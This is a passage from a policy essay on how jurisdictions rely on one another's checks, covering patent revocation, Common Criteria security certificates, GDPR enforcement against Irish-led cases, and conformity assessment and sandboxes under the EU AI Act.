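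The South African patent did not affect any of these decisions. Under the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty that almost every country has joined, patents for the same invention in different countries are independent of one another. A grant in one country does not oblige any other to grant, and a refusal does not undo a patent elsewhere, which is why the South African patent has survived Thaler's defeats abroad. No other state has agreed to validate South African patents. If patents worked like ship registration, Thaler could have stopped after his first success, and an office that checks only forms would have decided for the whole world whether an AI can be an inventor.

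Even in South Africa, any third party can apply to a court to revoke the grant, as Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* notes. South Africa in effect leaves substantive examination to the courts, which does little harm as long as most patents never matter to anyone but their owners.

### Cancelling a bad patent

Where one grant does cover many countries, the EPO can also revoke it in all of them. Anyone may file an opposition within nine months of the grant, and three experienced examiners then review the patent, led by someone who didn't chair the original examination. According to Managing IP's *Early Certainty from Opposition at the EPO*, a revocation takes effect in every member, extension and validation state where the owner has validated the patent. Morocco therefore receives the EPO's corrections as well as its mistakes, which is rare for host countries in other recognition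 systems.

After the nine-month opposition period, a challenger traditionally had to sue in one country after another. Since June 2023 the Unified Patent Court has been able to revoke a European patent for all participating EU states, though not for Spain, Poland or Britain. Cooley's *The UPC Three Years In* (2026) reports that in 2025 the court revoked the patent in 32% of the cases where someone asked it to, while opposition at the EPO led to revocation in 29%. By January 2026 the court had ruled on 56 counterclaims in which a firm accused of infringement attacked the patent. It revoked 30% of those patents, narrowed 29% and left 41% unchanged, according to Gruber (2026), in *[UPCKat] 2025 UPC Cases And Outcomes*.

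Zischka and Henkel (2014), cited by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, found an invalidity rate of 75% in appeals at Germany's Federal Patent Court. Such rates cover only patents that somebody thought worth challenging, so they can't be read as error rates for all grants. Estimates for patents in general are much lower. SWI (2024), an American research institute, estimated that fewer than 10% of the patents granted by the American office should have been refused.

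Opponents challenge only 2.1% of the EPO's grants, ranging from 8.5% in agriculture and food to 0.5% in digital technology. Since the EPO's own audit found problems affecting validity in 11.2%, oppositions could cover at most about a fifth of the flawed patents, even if every opponent picked a flawed one. The American law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that limited examination makes sense because owners license or litigate so few patents. Having courts examine the important ones closely is cheaper than giving examiners more time for all of them. His argument holds only if the flawed patents that do serious damage reach a court.

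Owners have some control over whether their patents can be revoked centrally. Until at least May 2030, they can opt a traditional European patent out of the Unified Patent Court, so that a challenger who has missed the opposition deadline must go to national courts. By June 2026 they were opting out about a third of new patents. Cooley notes that some companies opt out the narrow patents that protect their valuable products and leave in broader ones meant for suing others. Owners therefore have the most reason to opt out the patents that rivals would most like to remove.

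Counterclaims for revocation also succeeded at different rates across the court's divisions. The rate was 25% in Düsseldorf and 50% in Munich, Hamburg, Mannheim and The Hague, according to Taylor Wessing's *The measure of success for the UPC and its users*. Patent owners can often choose their division, so this difference could encourage forum shopping, though each figure rests on few cases. The four German divisions receive 77% of infringement actions even though three of them had the higher rate, so owners seem to care about other things too, such as the chance of a quick injunction.

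### Who has a reason to sue

Repair works as well as it does because a wrongly granted patent mostly harms competitors, who can read the published patent and usually know the technology. To get anything out of the patent, the owner has to threaten or sue them, which alerts them to the problem. Most challengers at the Unified Patent Court have been defending themselves against such suits. By December 2025 the court had received 415 counterclaims for revocation but only 88 separate revocation actions, according to Bristows, a law firm.

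Even competitors challenge too few patents, because a firm that gets one revoked pays the whole legal bill, while all its rivals are then free to use the invention. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster (2016) describe such challenges as a public good. When firms bring too few of them, consumers may go on paying higher prices. Revocation can also come too late. DataTreasury, an American company with two employees, used a patent to demand fees from banks. In 2013 a firm it had sued asked the American office to review the patent, and two years later a panel of patent judges revoked it as too broad and too vague. By then DataTreasury had collected $350 million in licence fees, according to Chien (2018).

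The victims in that case were banks, which had lawyers and lost only money. A patient with a badly designed hip implant can't read the certifier's file and may not connect the pain with the device for years. The patient also has no commercial reason to get the certificate withdrawn, and withdrawing it does not remove the implant. When a recognition system covers products that can injure people, public authorities therefore have to look for bad approvals, because the system can't count on the people at risk to find them as patent offices can, to some extent, count on competitors.

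## What do software security certificates and data protection rules show?

Two recognition systems already cover software companies. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, governments accept one another's certificates for goods such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national privacy authorities accept one authority's decision on whether a company has broken the law. In both systems, some members came to doubt the work of others. In 2014, the Common Criteria countries narrowed the range of certificates they accept automatically. The GDPR lets the other authorities outvote the one handling a case.

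### How a product gets a security certificate

From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency evaluated computer products for government use. According to Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), taxpayers paid for these evaluations, which could take two or three years, and products were always obsolete by the time they passed. European governments instead let vendors arrange and pay for evaluations by commercial laboratories. When the United States and its allies replaced their national standards with the Common Criteria in the mid-1990s, they adopted the European approach for all but the highest evaluation levels.

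The vendor writes a security target, which describes what the product should protect and against which threats. The target often follows a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a class of products. The vendor also picks an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1, which needs only functional testing, to EAL7, which needs a formally verified design. Commercial products rarely go beyond EAL4. A product with a higher level has been examined more thoroughly by the laboratory but does not necessarily have stronger defences.

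Next the vendor chooses a licensed laboratory in one of the participating countries and pays it to examine the product. The laboratory sends its report to that country's certification body, traditionally a government agency, which decides whether to issue the certificate. If it does, the other participants accept the certificate.

The vendor also has much control over what the laboratory examines. Anderson and Fuloria point out in *Certification and Evaluation* that Microsoft's Windows NT passed evaluation as a workstation without a disk, a setup of little use to most customers.

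### Choosing an easy laboratory

A vendor has reason to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The designers of the Common Criteria expected this, and gave national authorities the power to withdraw a laboratory's licence. But when Murdoch, Bond and Anderson wrote *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), they knew of no authority that had ever done so, and they reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

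Countries differed as well. Anderson wrote that people in the field generally considered Germany "almost impossibly difficult" and the Netherlands somewhere in the middle, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary. This is an expert's account of reputations, and nobody can test it as researchers tested the patent offices, because a vendor needs only one certificate and there are few second evaluations to compare. Anderson added that nobody inside the system could name the lenient countries publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

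In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the British government could then accept the French proposals, which would reduce road safety somewhat, or challenge the evaluation, which would damage confidence in Britain's own laboratories. It accepted the proposals. A government that sells its own certificates abroad therefore has a reason not to question certificates in general.

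Card terminals show how much the public certification body matters. Murdoch and colleagues found that the Ingenico i3300 card terminal had a compartment in the back large enough to hide a tapping device. A criminal only had to cut a small hole and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried shoppers' unencrypted PINs. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's report. The British banks' trade association, which ran this unofficial scheme, called its terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" and would not name the laboratory. A public review might also have missed the flaw, but it would at least have identified the laboratory, so that its licence could be withdrawn.

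Not every vendor looks for the easiest route to certification. *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) is a survey of clients by atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories. One vendor in the survey had taken a harder path because many of its customers wanted a particular assurance level. This fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which sellers choose a tougher certifier when buyers care about the difference. But a buyer who asks only for a certificate at a given level gives the vendor no reason to avoid the most lenient country that issues one.

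### Why governments cut back recognition

The original recognition arrangement, which dates from May 2000, covered certificates up to EAL4. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) reports that the participating governments met in Paris in September 2012 and agreed to rely on collaborative protection profiles, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together for each type of product. For everything else, they would recognise certificates only up to EAL2. All of them supported the new profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. The new arrangement took effect in September 2014 and left older certificates valid, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, the German certification authority.

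The American authorities had already stopped using assurance levels because they found them too subjective. Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reported that two laboratories could reach very different results on the same product, depending on what each decided to measure. Janine Pedersen, who ran the American scheme, said that evaluations had become more of a paperwork exercise than a test of the product. The Americans also wanted faster results, since some products were old by the time they passed.

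Gerald Krummeck, the head of atsec's German laboratory, inferred that some countries had stopped trusting other countries' certificates at the old levels. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Krummeck argued that detailed profiles were the wrong remedy, because no checklist can anticipate every product. Krummeck proposed instead to license laboratories on proven expertise, supervise them and ban the bad ones. Krummeck sold expert evaluations, so this was partly a defence of the business. But the arrangement did fail to specify how competent national schemes and laboratories had to be, or how anyone should oversee them, as atsec (2013) complained.

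The cut limits the harm that a lenient member can do. Its certificates still count everywhere, but at EAL2 they give buyers less assurance to rely on. Where a collaborative profile applies, it prescribes much of the testing and leaves the laboratory less room for leniency. Tighter testing rules also seem to have reduced leniency at the New York emissions stations.

Customers who need the greater assurance of an EAL4 evaluation outside the arrangement must pay its whole cost, as atsec (2012) warned. Under the old arrangement, a vendor could spread that cost over most of the world market. Vendors complained that they had to satisfy American and other customers separately. The replacement was also slow to arrive. A year after the Paris meeting, the official website listed 119 protection profiles, none of them collaborative.

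The first collaborative profiles appeared in 2015, and Anderson was unimpressed with them. By 2020, according to Anderson, vendors had captured the system outside Europe. American firms had their firewalls and routers evaluated against profiles written by their own industry, and Japanese firms did the same with printers and fax machines. Most customers could not tell these certificates from more demanding ones. If Anderson is right, narrowing recognition shifted some of the vendors' influence from choosing a laboratory to writing the requirements.

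Recognition has continued within the narrower limits. The American authorities list 52 products that atsec evaluated under European schemes, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC* (2026). Of these, atsec evaluated 33 under the Swedish scheme, 15 under the Italian and only four under the German, although the German scheme accounted for more than half of its European evaluations. Vendors that wanted to sell to the American government may have avoided the German scheme, but that scheme may also have handled different kinds of product.

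### What the EU's own scheme changed

European governments had a separate agreement, SOG-IS, to recognise certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards. Intelligence agencies from the participating states sat on its committee, and Anderson credits their informal cartel with keeping evaluations honest for a while. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) turned this agreement into EU law by setting up a single scheme, the EUCC, which began issuing certificates in 2025. Since March 2026, national schemes in the EU can no longer issue their own new Common Criteria certificates.

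The EUCC requires all member states to recognise its certificates, including those at the top levels, but involves much more supervision than the worldwide arrangement. Its two assurance levels are "substantial" and "high". A body that issues "high" certificates needs a special authorisation, and a team of its peers must assess it at least every five years, normally on site. This resembles the joint assessments of medical device certifiers, except that the reports go on a public website. If the body does not fix the faults its peers find, a group representing the national authorities may publish a negative opinion.

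When an assessor breaks the rules, the national authority must identify the affected certificates and may have another laboratory re-examine the products. However, the certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate, even if the body itself was at fault. The Common Criteria had no comparable duty to look back at old certificates.

A country outside the EU must sign an agreement with the Union to have its certificates recognised there. It needs an independent public authority with powers to investigate and punish, and for certificates at the high level it must also accept a form of peer assessment. These conditions cover the standard a country uses and also how it supervises its assessors, which was the gap atsec had complained about.

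The scheme has also opened certification to private companies. Murdoch and colleagues had treated the government's final decision as the main protection against vendors who choose easy laboratories. Under the EUCC, atsec runs a private certification body that works at both of the scheme's assurance levels. It has approved, and plans to work with, two of the company's own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany. Testers and certifiers should operate independently of each other under the regulation, so national authorities will have to judge whether sister companies meet this standard. The regulation does not require peer assessment of the certifier at the substantial level, which covers the certificate announced in atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate*.

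### One authority for each company

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, applies the same rules across the EU. If a company handles the data of people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads any investigation, and the other authorities accept the outcome. This arrangement, called the one-stop shop, saves companies from a separate investigation in every country. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads investigations of Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok because they all have their main EU establishment in Ireland.

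Most of the American firms chose Ireland years before the GDPR, largely for its low taxes and English-speaking workforce, so they did not go there to find a lenient privacy authority. People elsewhere in the EU still depend on the Irish regulator. Switching to another authority is also harder than sending a file to another laboratory, because the company has to make its decisions about data in the new country.

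The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where every national authority has a seat. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must follow the Board's ruling in its final decision. In the Meta case of 2023, the Board had two months to settle the dispute, according to EDPB (2023).

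The Common Criteria countries never had a procedure for voting on disputed certificates. If a government doubted a Spanish certificate, its main defence was to recognise fewer certificates from every country, including the strict ones.

### How the Board overruled Ireland

The Board's published rulings record the fines that Ireland proposed, so readers can see how much difference the other authorities made. The table covers four cases in which they forced a change.

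| Case | Inquiry opened | Decision announced | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach | 2019 | December 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information | 2018 | September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising | 2018 | January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
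| Meta, data transfers to the United States | 2020 | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the WhatsApp case, the Board found further violations and told Ireland to consider the whole Facebook group's turnover when setting the fine. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three.

In the Meta case, data protection authorities disagreed over whether Ireland should do more than order the company to suspend its transfers. Ireland thought anything more would be disproportionate. Several other authorities wanted a fine, an order dealing with data that Meta had already transferred, or both. The Board agreed with them on both points. It put the starting point for the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations*, and Ireland then settled on €1.2 billion. This was the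 largest GDPR fine up to that time, according to EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023).

The other authorities may be wrong. They lose nothing if a company moves jobs out of Ireland, so they may find it easier to be severe. But the same two-thirds rule stops a few zealous members from overruling the lead authority, and the gap between the drafts and the outcomes is large and always in the same direction. Fines go to the Irish treasury, so a wish to protect that revenue would not explain Ireland's low proposals. Concern for a major industry or fear of losing in court would explain them better.

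Later Irish draft decisions have met less resistance. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and the other authorities objected to neither draft. Ireland had probably learned what they would accept. If so, their power to override Ireland affects far more decisions than the few that reach a vote.

### Delay and Ireland's reply

An override is possible only once there is a draft to vote on, so it does little to prevent delay. The TikTok inquiry took more than three and a half years. Meta's breach began in July 2020, and by the time Ireland ordered the company to suspend its transfers, the EU and the United States were close to a new data agreement. The agreement took effect in July 2023, before the order's deadline, so Meta never had to stop the transfers.

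The Irish regulator has answered critics by citing its workload and the risk of losing in court. It leads an unusually large share of the biggest cases, against companies that can afford to contest every step. Irish law requires it to give these companies a fair hearing, they can appeal against its fines, and a court must confirm even the fines they don't appeal. A quick decision would not protect people if a judge later struck it down. The risk is real, since Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok have all gone to court over their fines.

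Workload explains well why the cases take years. It explains the low fines less convincingly, unless Ireland thought smaller fines would be easier to defend. The workload is also a weakness of the one-stop shop itself, which makes one small country responsible for companies with hundreds of millions of users elsewhere.

Other authorities have some options when the lead authority is slow. In an emergency they can act on their own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member, used this power in July 2023 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising, and that October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban across the whole European Economic Area. The Board can also order a new investigation. Ireland sued over three such orders, concerning Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that they interfered with a national regulator's independence. The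 EU's General Court rejected all three claims in January 2025.

### Deadlines from 2027

The EU's latest reform of GDPR enforcement, Regulation 2025/2518, deals mainly with delay. *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, traces the reform to criticism of slow complaint handling and mismatched national procedures. The regulation, which the Parliament and the member states adopted in November 2025, sets common criteria for which complaints authorities must take up and requires them to pass cross-border cases promptly to the lead authority. Investigations should normally finish within 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex.

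All but one of the cases in the table took longer than the extended limit of 27 months, so the deadlines would have made a large difference. But the regulation does not give the Irish regulator more staff or make companies less likely to sue, so the regulator may meet the deadlines by investigating less thoroughly.

Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the violation has stopped, although the person who complained may object, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* (2026). That should clear many simple cases, but a company could also break the rules until somebody complains, then stop and avoid a decision that other authorities would have reviewed.

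The regulation has produced no results yet. It has been in force since January 2026, but it covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027. An investigation that opens that month and takes the normal 15 months will end in mid-2028.

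## Where do AI rules rely on another jurisdiction's checks?

The EU's AI Act is the most important set of AI rules that relies on mutual recognition. Once a high-risk AI system has passed the required check in one member state, its maker can sell it in all 27. Outside the EU, governments rarely accept one another's AI checks, although accreditation lets companies use private certificates across borders.

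Most of the Act's checks have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and many states had not set up their authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Nobody can yet measure how strict each country will be, but it is already possible to see where one country's leniency would affect the others.

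### Who checks a high-risk system

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the examples of scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check. The Act calls the maker of a system the "provider". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, the term includes a company that has someone else develop a system and sells it under its own name.

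| System | Who checks it before sale | Who could be lenient | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it has fully applied EU standards, otherwise a notified body | The notified body or the state that designated it | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as exam scoring and credit scoring | The provider | The provider, and the authority that should catch its mistakes | 2 December 2027 |
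| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Usually the notified body that checks the product | The notified body or the state that designated it | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires | The same people as for other machines | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and trains | The authority that approves the vehicle | That authority | When the law for each sector includes the AI requirements |

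In the first four rows, the other member states must allow the system onto their markets, although they may inspect it afterwards. Cars have a separate approval process, which the Dutch authority used in 2026 for Tesla's driver assistance software.

A provider of biometric AI may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has endorsed, or substitutes written by the Commission. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one AI standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. If the others are still missing in December 2027, every provider of biometric AI will need a notified body to assess its system.

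The provider may choose any notified body in the EU that covers such systems. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, the national market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The provider then cannot choose its assessor, so the assessor does not risk losing a client. This protection does not cover face recognition for shops, banks or stadiums.

Missing standards therefore bring more outside checks, but they also leave assessors more to decide. Notified bodies for medical devices used to decide how much clinical evidence to ask for, and many asked for little. Without a standard, assessors of a face recognition system would similarly have to decide, for example, how many faces of each age and skin colour a test should include. Two honest assessors could decide very differently, and a provider would have good reason to prefer the one that asks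 for less.

For products in the third row, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the usual product assessment. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union kept that option in 2026, but only for makers that also apply standards covering all the AI requirements, so the option will be of little use until those standards exist.

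Legislators also moved machinery out of this group. The hypothetical hand guard will get its AI check under machinery law, and the Commission must add the necessary requirements to that law. If the guard's software relies on machine learning that changes its behaviour, the Portuguese maker will still need a notified body and can still choose one in Austria.

A system already on sale may avoid the new checks. If a provider has lawfully sold or supplied even one unit anywhere in the EU before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model across the EU without a new certificate, as long as the design does not change significantly. A first sale in the country with the weakest oversight therefore counts in all the others. Providers update most AI software often, so many will soon lose the exemption, but a provider may also delay a useful safety improvement to keep it.

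### How many authorities and assessors exist

Each member state had until August 2025 to name a notifying authority, which designates assessors, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counted nine states that had named both by 17 June 2026. Twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

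Germany's implementing law has since taken effect, on 29 July, and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026) reports that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The law may cover only some of the Act's duties.

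Other counts differ far more. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named contact points for only eight states, three of them awaiting a final decision. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, based its total on a list of the bodies that states had notified. Such a list can include every financial regulator, data protection office and court body with a role in enforcement. Few of these will have staff who can examine a machine learning model, so neither number is a good guide to how much checking will happen.

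Probably very few bodies are ready to certify biometric AI under the Act, about a year before every provider may need one. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British notified body, announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council. Neither can certify systems until a notifying authority has also designated it, and in June the Netherlands had only a draft law to name its notifying authorities.

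The European Union has made it easier for existing assessors to fill the gap. A notified body for lifts or medical devices may also check the AI requirements if its independence and competence were already checked under the relevant parts of the AI Act when it was designated. It must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028. According to the explanatory part of the regulation, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. If assessors have not obtained their new designation by then, makers could be left waiting, as happened with medical devices.

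An assessor that covers several kinds of product will need to apply only once for an AI designation that is valid for all of them. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper by the medical device assessors, had welcomed a coordinated approach because time was short. The simpler procedure saves assessors and officials from repeating paperwork, but if a lenient authority mistakenly designates an assessor for toys, lifts and pressure equipment, the mistake affects AI in all three, in every member state. Designations use a list of codes for kinds of AI and product, which should stop a specialist in one technology from certifying another if the authority assigns the codes carefully.

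In many countries, the officials who supervise AI assessors will be those who already supervise assessors of other products. Germany's network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, explained in *Notification*, a page that predates the new law, that the authorities supervising assessors for medical devices or radio equipment would take on the AI work unless the legislature decided otherwise. These officials know how to inspect an assessor, but they will also bring any weaknesses in their supervision, such as those that joint European inspections exposed after the breast implant scandal.

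How much a notified body examines also depends partly on its own choices. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes a service that evaluates technical documentation, quality management and supporting evidence. The Act gives assessors broader powers, including access to training and testing data and, in some cases, to the model itself. They must also run their own tests if they are not satisfied with the provider's. Because assessors make that judgment themselves, they may leave such powers unused, as in the breast implant case.

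### Systems that nobody outside the company has checked

For most of the listed uses, no outsider reviews the system before it goes on sale. The provider writes a technical file, declares that the system complies and registers it in an EU database. It may also conclude that a system for a listed use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It must document that conclusion and still register the system, though the 2026 amendments shortened the registration form. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but until they do, only the provider has assessed whether the system is high-risk.

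The first independent check, if there is one, therefore comes from a market surveillance authority. The Act has no general equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority, so a French authority that suspects that a Lithuanian program for sorting job applications breaks the rules can act in France without waiting for Lithuania. This avoids the worst delays of the GDPR's one-stop shop.

The provider's location still matters because its engineers and records are there. If the French authority needs evidence or action in Lithuania, EU market surveillance law lets it ask its Lithuanian counterpart for help. A poorly staffed Lithuanian authority could then slow the French case without making any decision itself.

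Providers from outside the EU have more freedom to choose a member state. Before they sell a high-risk system in the EU, they must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company that keeps the documents and answers to the authorities. The representative can be in any member state. Switching to another member state is much easier than under the GDPR, because an American or Chinese provider of hiring software only has to appoint a different representative.

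The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over some systems, including most of those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Even for these, the amended Act requires the AI Office to send the relevant parts of serious incident reports to the authority of the state where the company or its representative is located, and to inform that authority before inspecting the company.

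National authorities will differ in independence as well as in staff. Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, and Ireland first named its enterprise minister as the contact point, although it planned a separate AI office. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. A minister whose main task is attracting business may meet that standard, but has more reason than a data protection office to avoid upsetting a large employer.

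States also divide the work differently. Cyprus gave all the tasks to one commissioner, while Ireland spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the plans in mid-2025, found that states tended to centralise the designation of assessors and to split market surveillance. Splitting the work can let people who know hospitals oversee hospital software. It can also mean that offices pass a complaint back and forth, which may benefit a provider even if it didn't plan this.

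*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half of them apply the AI Act. According to the paper, differences in enforcement now threaten the single market more than differences between national rules do. The GDPR's record is consistent with this.

Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, are meant to provide another check, and all 27 states have named theirs. Since the 2026 amendments, however, they can no longer use the Act to request a provider's documents directly and must ask the market surveillance authority for them. That authority has to respond without undue delay, and the rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. But if it is slow or reluctant, it can now also delay an equality body's investigation into a hiring program.

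### Sandbox results

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The authority advises the company and supervises the tests, which can involve real users. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned, though states may share one. The AI Office may run another for the systems it supervises.

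When a company finishes its time in a national sandbox, the authority can give it written proof of what it did there and must write an exit report. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities in all member states must take these documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up their own assessments to a reasonable extent. The Act also aims for participation in any national sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the EU.

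A notified body is not obliged to certify a system just because officials in another country have examined it. But a German assessor with a long waiting list may test a system less after reading that those officials spent six months with it. If the officials were lenient, the German certificate would repeat their mistake, and nobody could tell from the certificate. Patent offices that use one another's searches face the same problem.

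A company could therefore look for the sandbox likely to give it the most favourable report. States may set conditions for entry, but they also want applicants, because the number of companies in a sandbox is an easy way to show that a country supports innovation. An authority that has advised a company for months may also find it awkward to report that the advice did not work. In addition, authorities cannot fine a company for breaking the Act in a sandbox if it followed the plan and the official guidance in good faith. A company with a doubtful product gains most from this protection where the guidance is least demanding.

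There are still reasons to rely on sandbox reports. Most high-risk systems would otherwise reach the market with no outside check, so even a lenient sandbox adds some scrutiny. The next assessor also gets more information from an exit report than from a certificate, because the report describes what the company tested and learned. Whether shopping for lenient sandboxes becomes a problem depends largely on how detailed those reports are. The Commission has to set common rules for sandboxes, and in 2026 legislators added governance to the subjects these rules must cover.

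States may also let companies test AI in cars, aircraft or machinery in real conditions outside a sandbox. Each state that does so must write its own framework and notify the Commission before using it. Permission to test on Spanish roads does not apply in Sweden, but the results go into the file that other authorities may later read, so a badly supervised trial can influence those authorities.

### Assessors outside the EU

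Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessor in a country outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The assessor must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Japan or Canada could certify AI systems for all 27 member states.

The EU's older agreements on conformity assessment cover particular kinds of product and predate the AI Act, so foreign assessors would need a new or extended agreement before they could use Article 39. The EU has reason to be cautious, because the Commission can investigate a weak assessor within the Union and take a lenient member state to court, but with a foreign government it can only use the terms of the agreement or threaten to end it. The word "equivalent" in Article 39 also leaves room for disagreement over an assessor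 that follows different procedures but claims the same results.

The 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States had poor results, which suggests that few such agreements will work quickly. An AI agreement would be even harder because the two sides would first need to agree on what a competent AI assessor does, and European standards bodies are still writing the tests. Even so, the EU's shortage of assessors will create pressure to accept foreign ones.

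Some countries outside Europe also rely on European checks, admitting medical devices on a European certificate. As more of these devices include AI, patients there will depend on European assessors to check the software too.

### Certificates for AI management

Companies can obtain an AI certificate without waiting for governments. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. An auditor who certifies a company confirms that it has such a management system and follows it, but not that any particular AI model is accurate or safe.

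The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which co-published the standard, does not certify anyone. A company seeking certification hires and pays a certification body, which may have accreditation from a national accreditation body. Many accreditation bodies have joined an international arrangement, long run by the International Accreditation Forum, to accept one another's accreditations. A certificate from an accredited certification body in India should therefore be as acceptable in Canada as one from an accredited Canadian body. If one accreditation body in the arrangement supervises its certification bodies poorly, customers in any country may trust unreliable certificates.

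Governments are generally not obliged to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of their own checks, and the certificate does not create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. It has influence because customers ask suppliers for it. As with security certificates, when buyers ask only whether a supplier has one, suppliers have a reason to choose the cheapest auditor. Anyone can also sell certificates without accreditation, and a hurried buyer may not notice that a certificate is unaccredited.

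Older management certificates show the danger of relying on someone else's checks. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, based on a local subcontractor's audit. A few weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. RINA denied responsibility. The factory's foreign customers had a certificate from an accredited certifier, but no one they relied on had made sure that workers could leave the building.

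This case shows that a certificate can pass through a subcontractor, a certifier and an accreditation body on different continents without any of them noticing an obvious danger. It is a single case under a different standard, so it can't show how often auditors get AI management wrong. Auditing AI is harder, because a biased model is less visible than a locked door. In 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence of those who audit AI management systems, to make auditing more consistent.

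Certificates would become more attractive to companies with weak risk management if laws began to reward them. Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one benchmark for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable. The law referred to the standard, not the certificate, so a court could still examine what the company had done.

### American states

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which apply to developers of the most capable models, rely far less on recognition than EU law does. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither state approves models before release. A developer therefore has no approval from one state to present in another, and no state has to treat compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own.

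California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking California's. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify. Because only federal rules on incident reporting can be substituted, a lenient state cannot use this provision to weaken California's law, but a federal agency could do so by enforcing good rules badly.

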